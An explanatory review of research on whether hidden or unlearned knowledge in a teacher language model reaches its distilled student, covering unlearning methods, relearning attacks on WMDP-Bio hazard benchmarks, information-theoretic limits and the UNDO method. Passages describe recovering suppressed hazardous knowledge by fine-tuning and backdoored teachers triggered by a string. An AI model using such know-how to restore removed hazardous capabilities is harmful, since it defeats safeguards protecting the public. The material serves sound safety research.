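# Whether knowledge hidden in a teacher model reaches its student in distillation

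## What are hidden knowledge and distillation?

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to get a smaller model that behaves much like a larger one and costs less to run. The teacher may also contain hidden knowledge, meaning knowledge that does not appear in its outputs. Hidden knowledge often results from unlearning, which is further training meant to delete chosen knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, while keeping the rest. The usual unlearning methods leave much of the targeted knowledge recoverable from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

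It is not obvious whether a student acquires such knowledge. In the simplest case, the student receives the teacher's outputs but none of its weights, which suggests that whatever the outputs leave out does not reach the student. But those weights produce the outputs, and a teacher's full list of probabilities contains far more detail than the text a user reads.

### Next-token probabilities and distillation

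A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to one. To write text, the software draws a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the network again. The user sees only the drawn tokens.

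In ordinary training, the target at each position is the token that came next in an existing text. Distillation can instead use the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, called soft labels. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a teacher gives 70% to Canberra, 20% to Sydney and 10% to Melbourne. The ordinary target would be Canberra alone, while the soft labels also show that Sydney is a likelier mistake than Melbourne.

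The standard measure of the gap between the two models is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. With $c$ for the text so far, $V$ for the vocabulary, $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p$ for the student's, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{a \in V} q(a \mid c)\,\log \frac{q(a \mid c)}{p(a \mid c)}.$$

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. A student that gave the three cities 50%, 30% and 20% would have a divergence of about 0.085 from the teacher above, and training would adjust the student's weights to reduce this. The formula weights each token by the teacher's probability for it, so a token that the teacher almost never produces has little effect on the student. The formula is not symmetric, and *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes this "forward" version from the "reverse" one,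 which swaps the two models and mainly penalises the student for favouring tokens to which the teacher gives low probability.

Logit distillation trains the student directly on the teacher's probabilities, either for the whole vocabulary or for only the most probable tokens. Using only the most probable tokens takes fewer resources, but the method must then handle the probability of the omitted tokens. It can drop that probability, rescale the retained values, or pool the omitted probability into a single bucket. Song and Zheng point out that these options compare the teacher and student differently and correct different things in the student. All forms of logit distillation need the teacher's probabilities, which many commercial interfaces do not provide, according to *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026).

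Sequence distillation does not use soft labels. The teacher writes responses, and the student trains on them as it would on human-written text. At each position, the student receives only the token the teacher sampled. A continuation that the teacher gives a probability of one in ten thousand will therefore be missing from most transfer datasets of modest size, whereas full soft labels include it every time.

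In both of these methods, the student usually learns from text it did not write. Once in use, it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this mismatch by having the student write the text and the teacher score it position by position. Song and Zheng describe a student that makes a wrong step in a mathematical solution, after which the teacher's original solution no longer shows how to continue. On-policy distillation changes which text the teacher gives guidance on, and it can still use soft labels. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes merging several specialist models into one by on-policy distillation over the full vocabulary.

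Developers must also choose the student's starting weights. Some students start from random values, but many start from a trained model, sometimes a cut-down copy of the teacher. This choice can affect what the student learns from the teacher. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that when the two share a base model, the teacher's traits can pass to the student through outputs unrelated to those traits, an effect known as subliminal learning.

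### How unlearning works

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model is to keep it out of the training data, but Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that precise filtering is still impractical at the scale of modern training sets. Unlearning instead tries to remove the knowledge from a trained model. It needs some examples from the forget domain (what the model should lose) and the retain domain (what it should keep). Lee and colleagues use three unlearning methods, each representative of a wider family.

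Gradient difference reverses ordinary training on the forget domain. It minimises $-L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}$, where both terms are the usual next-token prediction loss. This lowers the probability the model gives to the correct continuations of forget-domain text while preserving its predictions on the retain domain.

Maximum entropy trains the model to be uncertain about forget-domain text rather than wrong about it. It minimises $L_{\text{uniform}} + L_{\text{retain}}$, where the first term is the KL divergence between the model's distribution on forget-domain text and a uniform distribution. A model that fits this objective perfectly would give every token in the vocabulary the same probability of coming next in such a text.

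Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. One loss term pushes the activations at chosen layers towards a random direction on forget-domain text, and a second keeps the activations on retain-domain text close to their original values. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) writes the first term as $\sum_t \lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2$, where $h(t)$ is the activation at token $t$, $u$ is the random vector and $c$ here is a scaling constant.

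### Suppressed and removed knowledge

A model can satisfy any of these objectives and still contain knowledge that a little training would bring back. The usual test is the relearning attack, in which an evaluator fine-tunes the model on forget-domain data and records how fast the knowledge returns. The knowledge was suppressed if a little training restores it, and removed if restoring it takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. The ideal comparison is an oracle model, which developers train from the start without the forget-domain data. Without some such comparison, the number of training steps means little, because any capable model can learn new material.

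*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) gives an extreme case of suppression, editing a small experimental model so that it no longer produces a memorised secret. One step of training on the secret restored it, while fifty steps of training without the secret left its probability below 0.3%. The outcome of an attack therefore depends on the attacker's data, and just as much on the learning rate, which is the size of the adjustment at each step.

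Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, varied the learning rate systematically. They took public models produced by nine different methods intended to unlearn WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP. WMDP is a multiple-choice benchmark that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They fine-tuned each model on up to 1,020 of the WMDP-Bio questions, in batches of six, and tested it on 255 others. The attack succeeded if accuracy on the held-out questions passed 60% within 510 steps.

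At the lowest learning rate, seven of the nine models never passed 60% in the 510 steps. At the highest rate, which was thirty times larger, all nine did, after an average of 20 to 66 steps (roughly 120 to 400 questions) depending on the method. The table shows four of the nine, along with two models for comparison. ELM and TAR are unlearning methods that other groups had published earlier.

| Model | Accuracy before the attack | Steps to pass 60%, lowest rate | Steps to pass 60%, highest rate |
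|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 48.2% | 93 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | not within 510 (55.8%) | 23 |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | not within 510 (44.4%) | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | not within 510 (30.7%) | 66 |
| Pretrained on filtered data | 40.8% | no result | 126 |

TAR shows that testing only one setting can be misleading. An evaluator who tried only the lowest rate would have seen accuracy barely move in 510 steps and might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

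The model in the last row is the closest in the experiment to an oracle model. Its developers filtered hazardous biology out of its pretraining data. It started with a higher accuracy than any of the nine unlearned models, but took about two to six times as many steps to reach 60%. The comparison is rough because this model was pretrained separately and is not a version of the Llama model trained on filtered data. Still, it suggests that the nine methods mostly suppressed knowledge rather than removing it. Rosati and colleagues concluded that none of the methods can prevent a relearning attack once the attacker tries enough learning rates. Their own defence made the attacks fail by rescaling weights so that fine-tuning becomes unstable. But it doesn't delete the knowledge, and they prove that an attacker who knows about the defence can undo it by adding layers to the model.

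Low accuracy before an attack doesn't show that knowledge was removed either, and may even be a sign that it remains. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), models treated with the methods that looked best before the attack tended to regain the most accuracy. On Zephyr-7B, RMU brought accuracy on the forget domain close to chance, and relearning then raised it by 28 percentage points. However, a cruder method, which only raises the loss on the forget domain, had damaged Zephyr's general abilities too, and the attack raised the model's general accuracy from 26% to 55%. Part of its recovery on the forget domain was therefore arguably a repair of this general damage rather than a return of specific knowledge.

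There is some evidence that unlearning can do better. Xiao and colleagues found that standard methods mainly change the few directions along which a model's activations vary most, and that relearning easily reverses those changes. They combined an existing loss with two techniques that steer the changes away from these directions. On WMDP-Bio, where the original model scored 64.0%, RMU lowered accuracy to 26.7% and a relearning attack raised it to 49.8%. The best combination lowered accuracy to 22.8% and the attack raised it to only 26.4%, while the model lost little general knowledge. The attacker trained on questions chosen to share as little information as possible with the test questions, so the recovery after RMU is good evidence that the model still had the knowledge. The best combination's low accuracy after one attack is compatible with removal, but establishing removal would take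 a comparison with an oracle model and attacks at a range of learning rates like the one above.

### Forms of hidden knowledge

Suppression by unlearning is only one reason a teacher's outputs might not show something it knows. Unlike the others, it changes the teacher's outputs on inputs from the forget domain. Even if the transfer data, the inputs on which the student learns to match the teacher, are full of biology questions, the teacher's responses to them are poor. It is uncertain whether the altered probabilities retain a trace of the original knowledge. Questioning the student will not settle this, since it may have copied both the poor responses and the trace. The appropriate test is again a relearning attack, and Lee and colleagues report that fresh students mostly do not acquire the suppressed capability.

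Knowledge may also be fully accessible in the teacher when the transfer data never elicits it. For example, a teacher might answer chemistry questions well while its student trains only on the teacher's summaries of news articles. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) describes distillation as a "lossy projection" in which the training objective compares teacher and student only on the transfer inputs, and only in the outputs recorded there. Wang worries that students lose desirable properties, such as well-judged confidence, without anyone noticing. Undesirable knowledge may be lost in the same way, but this isn't guaranteed, because the student may still resemble the teacher where the objective doesn't constrain it. Whether it does has to be tested, and in this example an evaluator can start by asking the student chemistry questions.

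A third possibility is a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Sumit and colleagues trained teachers to give a fixed refusal whenever the meaningless string "tq" appeared in a request. Llama teachers trained with the string at the end of the request refused essentially every time it appeared there, and about once in a thousand requests without it. An evaluator who did not know the trigger would see an ordinary model. They also note two earlier studies in which simple backdoors with rare triggers did not reach the student unless the student's training included the trigger. A backdoor is more a behaviour than a form of knowledge, but it poses the same problem for anyone judging a student by its visible outputs.

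These forms can overlap. If a developer distils an unlearned teacher on data that also avoid the forget domain, and the student lacks the forgotten knowledge, the developer can't tell from that result whether the unlearning or the choice of data was responsible. For the same reason, evidence about one form is weak evidence about another.

### Why the question matters

Distillation is now "a routine step in building small language models", as Sumit and colleagues put it. For *Gemma 2* (2024), a family of models with downloadable weights, Google trained the smaller models on a teacher's token probabilities. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters from the French company Mistral, all under a licence that lets anyone download and modify them. Mistral pruned a 24-billion-parameter parent, cutting away its less important parts, and then trained what was left to match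 the parent's probabilities using forward KL divergence. It repeated the process for each smaller size. The largest student scores 79.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 81.0% for the parent. It took far less training than comparable models need from scratch.

There is no indication that the Ministral models carry hidden hazardous knowledge. But their recipe gives a student both soft labels and inherited weights from its parent, and either might carry knowledge that doesn't appear in the parent's behavior. Anyone who downloads such a model can fine-tune it privately, which is all that a relearning attack requires. If suppressed knowledge survives distillation, a developer who unlearns a parent model and releases its students has released models from which that knowledge can be recovered. If it does not survive, distillation, which developers already use to cut costs, could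 turn suppression into something close to removal, as Lee and colleagues propose.

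## By what routes could a student acquire what its teacher hides?

Four things determine a student's final weights: its starting weights, the transfer inputs, the teacher's outputs on those inputs, and the randomness of training, such as the order of the examples. The teacher's weights can influence the student only through those outputs, or if a developer copies them into the student's starting weights. If none of the four depends on a piece of hidden knowledge, the student cannot contain any information about it.

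This follows only if the list is complete. Suppose a developer trains twenty students and keeps the one with the best score on a biology test. The test's answers then influence which student the developer keeps, so they belong on the list too. On-policy distillation adds nothing to the list. Although the student writes the text itself, its current weights can contain only information from its starting weights, the prompts and the teacher's earlier outputs.

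### The data-processing inequality

Information theory makes the argument exact. Suppose the hidden knowledge $K$ is the four-digit combination of a safe, chosen at random. An outsider faces 10,000 equally likely possibilities, or about 13.3 bits of uncertainty. The mutual information $I(K;Z)$ is the average number of bits by which seeing data $Z$ reduces this uncertainty. A note giving the first digit leaves 1,000 possibilities, so it carries about 3.3 bits. Data independent of the combination carry none.

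Now let $Z$ stand for the starting weights $\theta_0$, the transfer inputs $X$ and the teacher's outputs $Y$ together, and let $\theta_S$ be the student's final weights. The total information that $Z$ and $\theta_S$ jointly carry about $K$ splits in two ways, where the bar means "given":

$$I(K;Z) + I(K;\theta_S \mid Z) = I(K;\theta_S) + I(K;Z \mid \theta_S).$$

The second term on the left is zero, because training adds nothing to $Z$ except randomness unrelated to $K$. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so $I(K;\theta_S) \le I(K;Z)$, which is the data-processing inequality. Processing can make data easier to use, as *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) explains, but it cannot create information.

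The same splitting rule divides the upper limit into three parts:

$$I(K;\theta_S) \le I(K;\theta_0) + I(K;X \mid \theta_0) + I(K;Y \mid \theta_0, X).$$

No part can be negative, so the student can carry information about the combination only if at least one part is above zero. The parts correspond to three routes: the starting weights, the transfer text and the teacher's outputs.

The "given" conditions matter because two pieces of information can reveal a secret together even if neither does alone. Suppose the starting weights contain a random four-digit number, and the teacher's outputs reveal the last four digits of the sum of that number and the combination. An outsider who has only one of these numbers learns nothing about the combination, but one who has both can find it by subtraction.

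*Position* (2026), a paper on business uses of language models, applies a similar inequality to distillation. It says that the student can learn no more about how the teacher solves a task than the information in the teacher's outputs, given the inputs. *Position* describes the inequality as conceptual. The inequality covers only the last of the three parts, so it holds when the starting weights and inputs carry nothing relevant, which is seldom true when the student starts from a trained model.

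### Two teachers with identical outputs

Treating $K$ as random makes more sense for the combination to a safe than for a fact of chemistry, which could not have been otherwise. Comparing two teachers avoids this problem. One learned $K$ and now suppresses it, while the other, an oracle model, never learned it. Suppose both give exactly the same probabilities at every position in the transfer data.

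A developer distils a student from each teacher, using the same starting weights, inputs and random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). At the first step the two students have the same weights and targets, so they receive the same update, and this repeats at every later step. The final students therefore have identical weights, and no relearning attack could distinguish them. If the hardware makes training runs vary slightly, the two teachers would still produce the same range of students.

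The amount of knowledge in the first teacher's weights makes no difference. This is compatible with Wang's objection that the training objective doesn't constrain a student outside the transfer data. The student may behave unexpectedly there, but nothing that only the suppressing teacher knew would be the cause.

However, the comparison does not show that the students are ignorant of $K$, because identical outputs rule out only one route. Both students might still know $K$ if their common starting weights already contained it or the transfer text stated it.

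### The three routes

A student can inherit hidden knowledge through its starting weights. Suppose a company's model has memorised the safe combination from an old email. The developer applies unlearning to the email, then prunes a copy of the model to use as the student and keeps the original as the teacher. The transfer data consist of cookery questions. The student's weights held the combination before it was trained on any of the teacher's outputs, and the student will lose it only if training on cookery overwrites it. Unlearning by imitation can fail in the same way. Lee and colleagues trained two models to match the same oracle model's outputs almost perfectly. The one that started with the capability meant to be forgotten relearned it much faster than the one that started from random weights.

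A student with random starting weights can still learn the combination from the transfer text if the old email is there. Ordinary next-token training on the email would teach it directly. Logit distillation is less direct, because the email is only an input and the target is the teacher's distribution. But if the email gives the combination twice, even an oracle model is likely to predict it the second time, and its soft labels then pass the digits to the student. Using a teacher that doesn't know the combination therefore doesn't protect against transfer data that contains it. However, forget-domain text in the inputs need not teach the student the hidden knowledge. Lee and colleagues used transfer data that included the forget domain, relying on the teacher's poor responses to it.

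The remaining route is through the teacher's outputs. When asked for the combination, the unlearned teacher replies that it doesn't know. But it also gives a probability of 0.2% to starting its answer with a 7, and 0.1% to each of the other digits. Full soft labels would include this difference. After unlearning by gradient difference, the correct digit could instead have a conspicuously low probability, which could also reveal it. How much of this information survives in real soft labels has to be measured.

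The teacher's outputs on other subjects may also depend on the combination. The same weights produce all its outputs, so memorising the email may have very slightly shifted its probabilities on cookery questions. These shifts would mean nothing to a human reader. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) describes an earlier proof that a small enough step of imitation moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are, if the two models share starting weights.

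### Similar outputs are not identical outputs

No real unlearning method makes a teacher's outputs identical to an oracle model's. For sequence distillation, the data-processing inequality also bounds the effect of a small difference. If the KL divergence between the two teachers' next-token distributions averages $\varepsilon$, the divergence over $n$ sampled tokens is $n\varepsilon$, and the divergence between the resulting students is at most $n\varepsilon$.

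If $\varepsilon$ is one millionth and the developer samples 1,000 tokens, the total is 0.001. An evaluator who examined the student and guessed which of the two teachers it came from would then be right at most about 51% of the time. Over a billion tokens the total is 1,000, and the limit on the evaluator's accuracy no longer rules anything out. Soft labels remove the guarantee even sooner, because one probability that differs in the sixth decimal place is enough, in principle, to identify the teacher.

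But someone could identify the teacher without learning what it hides. On forget-domain text, a perfect maximum entropy teacher would give uniform probabilities, which would be easy to tell apart from an oracle model's poorly informed guesses. These probabilities would suggest only that this kind of text was a target of unlearning, and would contain nothing about the combination. The distance between a teacher and an oracle model is therefore an imperfect measure of how much hidden knowledge the teacher reveals.

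### Information that a student cannot use

Mutual information measures everything that could be extracted with unlimited computation, but a student's computation is limited. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but someone who cannot break the code learns almost nothing from them.

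They define usable information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader is able to run. In the notation used here, it is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to K) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(K) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(K \mid Z),$$

where each $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest average prediction error, measured as log loss, that the family can achieve without $Z$ or with it. If the family includes every possible predictor, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. For a restricted family, computation can increase the amount, as decoding a message does, so the data-processing inequality no longer holds. But Xu and colleagues also prove that data independent of $K$ contain no usable information about it for any family. A student whose ingredients are truly independent of the combination is safe from every attacker. If the dependence is merely small, the number of bits is a poor guide to what a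 student will learn or what an attacker could later extract.

Sometimes the hidden information is only faint in the teacher's outputs, and a student can pick it up from enough samples. It takes roughly 10,000 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from a fair one. A student that trains on sampled text is in a similar position, since each sample is one flip. Soft labels give the student the 51% probability directly.

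In other cases the student may be unable to use the information. Chauhan and Shah trained a small teacher network to recognise handwritten digits. It had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that its training ignored. They then trained a student on random noise to match only the spare outputs. When the student shared the teacher's starting weights, it recognised 64.3% of digits. When they averaged the teacher's spare outputs with those of four teachers that had other starting weights, the student's accuracy fell to 19.8%, where guessing would give 10%.

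On pictures of digits, the spare outputs carried an estimated 1.84 bits about the digit in both cases, out of a possible 3.32. Chauhan and Shah conclude that the change was in the student's ability to use the information. That is plausible, but the equal estimates are weaker evidence than they seem, because the student learned from outputs on noise, where the amount of information may have changed.

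### Knowledge that a student can work out

Much scientific knowledge, unlike a random safe combination, can be deduced from other knowledge that a developer wants to keep. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that has a few basic concepts, called axioms, and builds others from them, called theorems. In the example, a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Even a developer who removes "tiger" perfectly must keep "big" and "striped", or the model also loses "zebra". A user can then define a tiger in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again.

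The example is a thought experiment, but it shows a limit that no distillation method can overcome. The oracle model in the two-teacher comparison was never trained on tigers but can still reconstruct one, so a student that is indistinguishable from the oracle's student may do the same. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) similarly argues that a model retrained without someone's records may still infer that person's health status from records of similar people and a few details in the prompt.

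The clues may also be scattered through the training text, with no user to assemble them. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances, with noise added, between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away. No training document revealed where City 50337 was, but the fine-tuned model could identify it as Paris and answer questions about its food. The ability was unreliable, and in another task the model failed to learn some mathematical functions from examples of their inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks where both were tested, which suggests that stronger models are better at such inferences.

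To prevent a model from working something out, a developer would have to remove everything that leads to it. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, calls this the forget-closure, which includes paraphrases, intermediate results and chains of reasoning that end in the target. Yang wants to remove a theorem's forget-closure and ask the model to prove the theorem again from what remains, as a test of whether models can make discoveries. For a hazardous result in biology, the forget-closure could include much ordinary biology. The developer would then have to choose between losing useful knowledge and leaving the model a way to work out the hazardous result.

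A model that works out an answer can look much like one that remembers it. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that, on most of the models tested, five unlearning methods left facts easier to recover through multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts, than through direct ones. The paper infers that the methods block direct retrieval but leave deeper connections intact. A model might also reach the answer by combining facts it was supposed to keep. Putting the same questions to an oracle model would help separate the two explanations. If the oracle answered them just as well, the unlearned model would not need any suppressed knowledge to do so.

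## Does a fresh student inherit a capability its teacher has suppressed?

A fresh student mostly does not inherit a suppressed capability, according to the most direct experiments so far. Lee and colleagues suppressed a capability in several small teachers, distilled each teacher into a student with random starting weights, and fine-tuned both to see how fast they relearned it. The students relearned it more slowly than their teachers, and the slowest students took almost as long as a model that had never had it. However, at least one student relearned quickly, and all of these models were far smaller than the ones people use.

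### The language and arithmetic settings

Lee and colleagues pretrained their own models, so they could make a true oracle model for each capability. Evaluators of public models seldom have such a model.

In the language setting, Korean was the forget domain and English the retain domain. The original model had 100 million parameters and used a scaled-down version of the Gemma 2 architecture. It trained on about two billion tokens of web text, half in each language, while the oracle model trained on about one billion tokens of English alone. Performance was measured by loss on held-out text, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token, so lower is better. The original model's loss was 4.94 on English and 3.47 on Korean, equivalent to typical probabilities of 0.7% and 3.1% for the correct token. The two losses aren't comparable because tokens differ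 in size between the two languages, but the model was clearly weak even in English.

In the arithmetic setting, the forget domain was multiplication and division, and the retain domain was addition and subtraction. Lee and colleagues generated a million problems, some written as bare equations such as "36 / 9 = 4" and others as short word problems. Numbers went up to 50 for addition and subtraction and up to 20 for multiplication and division. After training on these problems mixed with ordinary English text, a model with 300 million parameters solved 87.5% of addition and subtraction problems and 86.8% of multiplication and division problems. The oracle model trained without multiplication and division.

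Selective forgetting is arguably harder in arithmetic than in language. Korean and English text share few tokens and little context, while multiplication and addition problems look much alike and use the same numbers.

### Matching an oracle model's outputs

Before testing any real unlearning method, Lee and colleagues tested an ideal one. The goal of unlearning is a model that behaves like an oracle model, so they trained directly for that behavior, using logit distillation with the oracle as the teacher. Each setting had two students. One was the original model, which knew the forget domain, and the other was a fresh student. Both trained on the same kinds of text, including text from the forget domain, and both ended with a KL divergence from the oracle close to zero.

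Lee and colleagues then ran a 500-step relearning attack on the oracle and both students. They used about eight million tokens in the language setting and two million in the arithmetic setting, and recorded the best result from ten learning rates. The student that had started as the original model quickly relearned the forget domain. The fresh student and the oracle both learned it slowly, at roughly the same rate.

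An evaluator who judged these models by their behaviour, even with access to every probability, would have found the two students almost identical to the oracle, and so to each other. The evaluator would have missed that one of them still had most of what it needed to read Korean or multiply. The students had the same teacher, objective and kinds of text, so the starting weights are the only plausible explanation. The divergence was close to zero but not zero, so the original model's outputs may have kept faint traces of its knowledge, but those traces would also have come from its starting weights.

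The transfer text itself seems to have taught the fresh student almost nothing useful about Korean. Half of the text in the language setting was Korean, and the training targets were the predictions of a teacher whose Korean had been suppressed. The student then relearned Korean no faster than an oracle that had never trained on any. A student might still learn a single fact that the text repeats, like the safe combination in the old email.

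The first author later proposed an explanation in a personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. In this account, a network's weights support many behaviours at once, and training it to stop showing one of them mostly changes how existing structure connects to the outputs. Fine-tuning on the forget domain then only has to restore that connection. The author presents this as an intuition without a formal argument, and also suspects that no method applied to a finished model will ever remove a capability robustly with little compute.

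The experiment cannot establish that much, since it tested only one objective, which constrained only the model's outputs. Methods that act on the weights or activations might do better. Xiao and colleagues' results are a reason to keep the question open.

### Distilling suppressed teachers

Distilling an oracle model can't show whether hidden knowledge passes to a student, because an oracle contains no hidden knowledge. Lee and colleagues therefore needed teachers that still had the capability but suppressed it. They made six by applying gradient difference, maximum entropy and RMU separately to the original model in each setting. The unlearning was brief, with gradient difference and maximum entropy each taking at most 100 steps on the language model and 10 on the arithmetic model, and RMU taking at most 500 on either.

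They then trained a fresh student of the same size on each teacher's full soft labels. Each student trained on the original model's pretraining data, including the forget domain, for as many steps as the original model. They call the whole procedure Unlearn-and-Distill.

The methods produced very different outputs on Korean text. Maximum entropy raised the loss from 3.47 to 12.38, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. A model that gave the same probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma 2's vocabulary would have a loss of 12.45, so this teacher's predictions on Korean were close to uniform. Gradient difference raised the loss above 30 at every learning rate Lee and colleagues tried, which means the typical probability of the correct token was less than one in ten trillion.

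The gradient difference teacher was therefore avoiding the correct tokens, and this avoidance could in principle reveal them. But the forward KL divergence gives almost no weight to tokens that the teacher considers so improbable. Once the student's probabilities for these tokens are also negligible, training does very little to make the student match which of them is lowest.

All the students were more resistant to relearning than their teachers, and some were nearly as resistant as the oracle. Lee and colleagues conclude that distillation passes on a teacher's behaviour but not its hidden capabilities.

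The comparison with the teachers is good evidence that most of the capability did not pass to the students. Showing that none of it passed is harder, because the students would have to match the oracle, and most of them did not clearly do so.

Even a student that matched the oracle exactly in a relearning attack might have acquired a little knowledge of Korean from its teacher. About half of the text that a maximum entropy teacher's student trains on is Korean, and the student is trained to make nearly uniform guesses throughout that text. This could make Korean slightly harder to learn later, which could cancel out the benefit of the acquired knowledge in the attack.

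A stricter control would isolate the effect of the teacher's hidden knowledge. An experimenter could apply the same unlearning method to an oracle model, which never learned Korean, distil a fresh student from it, and compare that student with the suppressed teacher's student. Both students would have trained on near-uniform targets for Korean, but only one would have had a teacher that knew the language. Lee and colleagues instead compared each student with its own teacher and with an oracle trained in the ordinary way.

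### When suppression is weak

The clearest failure was RMU on arithmetic, where the student relearned quickly. Its teacher was poor from the start. The table compares that teacher with the original model, the maximum entropy teacher, and RMU at other learning rates.

| Model | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 79.5% | 1.3% |
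| RMU, learning rate 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 75.8% | 22.8% |
| RMU, learning rate 8 × 10⁻⁶ (the teacher) | 61.5% | 6.8% |
| RMU, learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 44.3% | 2.5% |
| RMU, learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 14.0% | 0.0% |

None of the RMU settings separated the two domains well. A gentler setting left the model able to solve more than a fifth of the multiplication and division problems, and a harsher one also destroyed its ability to add and subtract. Lee and colleagues picked the learning rate that seemed the best compromise.

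An accuracy of 6.8% probably understates how much information about multiplication the teacher's outputs contained, because accuracy counts only the problems the model gets right. Suppose that for 7 × 8 the teacher assigns a probability of 40% to 54 and 35% to 56. Its answer is wrong, but its soft labels still mark 56 as a strong candidate. Over many thousands of problems, a student could learn a good deal about multiplication from a teacher that nearly always answers incorrectly.

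Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to weak suppression, and they list as a limitation that their method depends on the quality of the initial unlearning. However, maximum entropy directly sets the probabilities that the student will later copy, whereas RMU's objective doesn't specify what the outputs should be. The trace might come from that difference instead. Distilling a student from each of the RMU models in the table would help settle this by showing whether students relearn faster when their teachers have higher remaining accuracy.

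In a preliminary experiment, Lee and colleagues took a small model trained on TinyStories, a collection of very simple short stories, and used unlearning to suppress its ability to tell stories involving trees. They then distilled it into a small student, which was vulnerable to relearning that ability.

They also tried distillation without any unlearning, removing the forget-domain text from the transfer data instead. One of the team reported that in the TinyStories setting, the student still did well on the forget domain. In the language setting, the filtering did prevent the student from learning the forget domain. The proposed explanation is that the forget and retain domains in TinyStories have similar contexts. After "The bird flew up into the", for example, a teacher that has learned about trees will give "tree" a fair probability even if the next word in the story is "sky". On English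 text, by contrast, a teacher rarely predicts a Korean word.

Lee and colleagues mention these tests only in a footnote and in replies to comments, and give no figures, so the tests are weak evidence. But if the explanation is right, forgetting Korean is an unusually favourable case. Hazardous biology shares much of its vocabulary and many of its contexts with ordinary biology, so it is more like trees in children's stories than like a foreign language.

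### Resetting only part of the student

Training a fresh student takes a lot of compute, in these experiments about as much as retraining the model on filtered data. Lee and colleagues were surprised that it took so much. They suggested that their original models might have been undertrained, which would make the compute used for pretraining look small by comparison, or that softening the teacher's probabilities might have sped up the distillation.

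To reduce the cost, they developed a method called UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. It begins with ordinary unlearning, which produces a suppressed model. The next step makes a damaged copy of that model to serve as the student. Finally, the suppressed model acts as the teacher, and distillation repairs the damage. The student's starting weights are

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N.$$

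Here $\theta$ is the suppressed model's weights, and $N$ is a set of random weights like those of a new network (with zeros for parameters such as biases). $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original weights to discard, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the random noise. The student starts as an exact copy of its teacher when $\alpha$ is 0 and as a fresh network when $\alpha$ is 1.

Most of the small-model experiments used a $\beta$ of 0.1. With a weight of 0.50, a random value of −0.20 and an $\alpha$ of 0.6, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.20), or 0.188. Nearly all of the change comes from shrinking the old weight rather than from the noise. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that $\alpha$ had a large effect on both robustness and the compute required, while $\beta$ had a much smaller one.

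Distillation continued until the student reached at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain domain or had gone through the pretraining data once. The team then measured robustness on a scale where 0 means the student resisted relearning no better than the suppressed model and 1 means it resisted as well as the oracle. More damage made the student more robust but took more compute to repair. In the language setting, the relation was roughly linear, and even an $\alpha$ of 0.2 made a noticeable difference. Arithmetic needed an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55 for a meaningful gain.

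This fits the view in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that sufficient damage is necessary for robust removal but doesn't guarantee it. The amount needed probably depends on the model and the capability, so a developer can't choose a safe value of $\alpha$ in advance and has to test the choice by attacking the finished student.

At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute, which Lee and colleagues measured in training steps. The saving may be smaller, because each step of distillation also runs the teacher. This adds roughly a third to the compute per step if the teacher and student are the same size, so 60–80% of the steps would take about 80–107% of the compute. UNDO also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, though critics argue that a classifier that needs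 little compute could label the rest.

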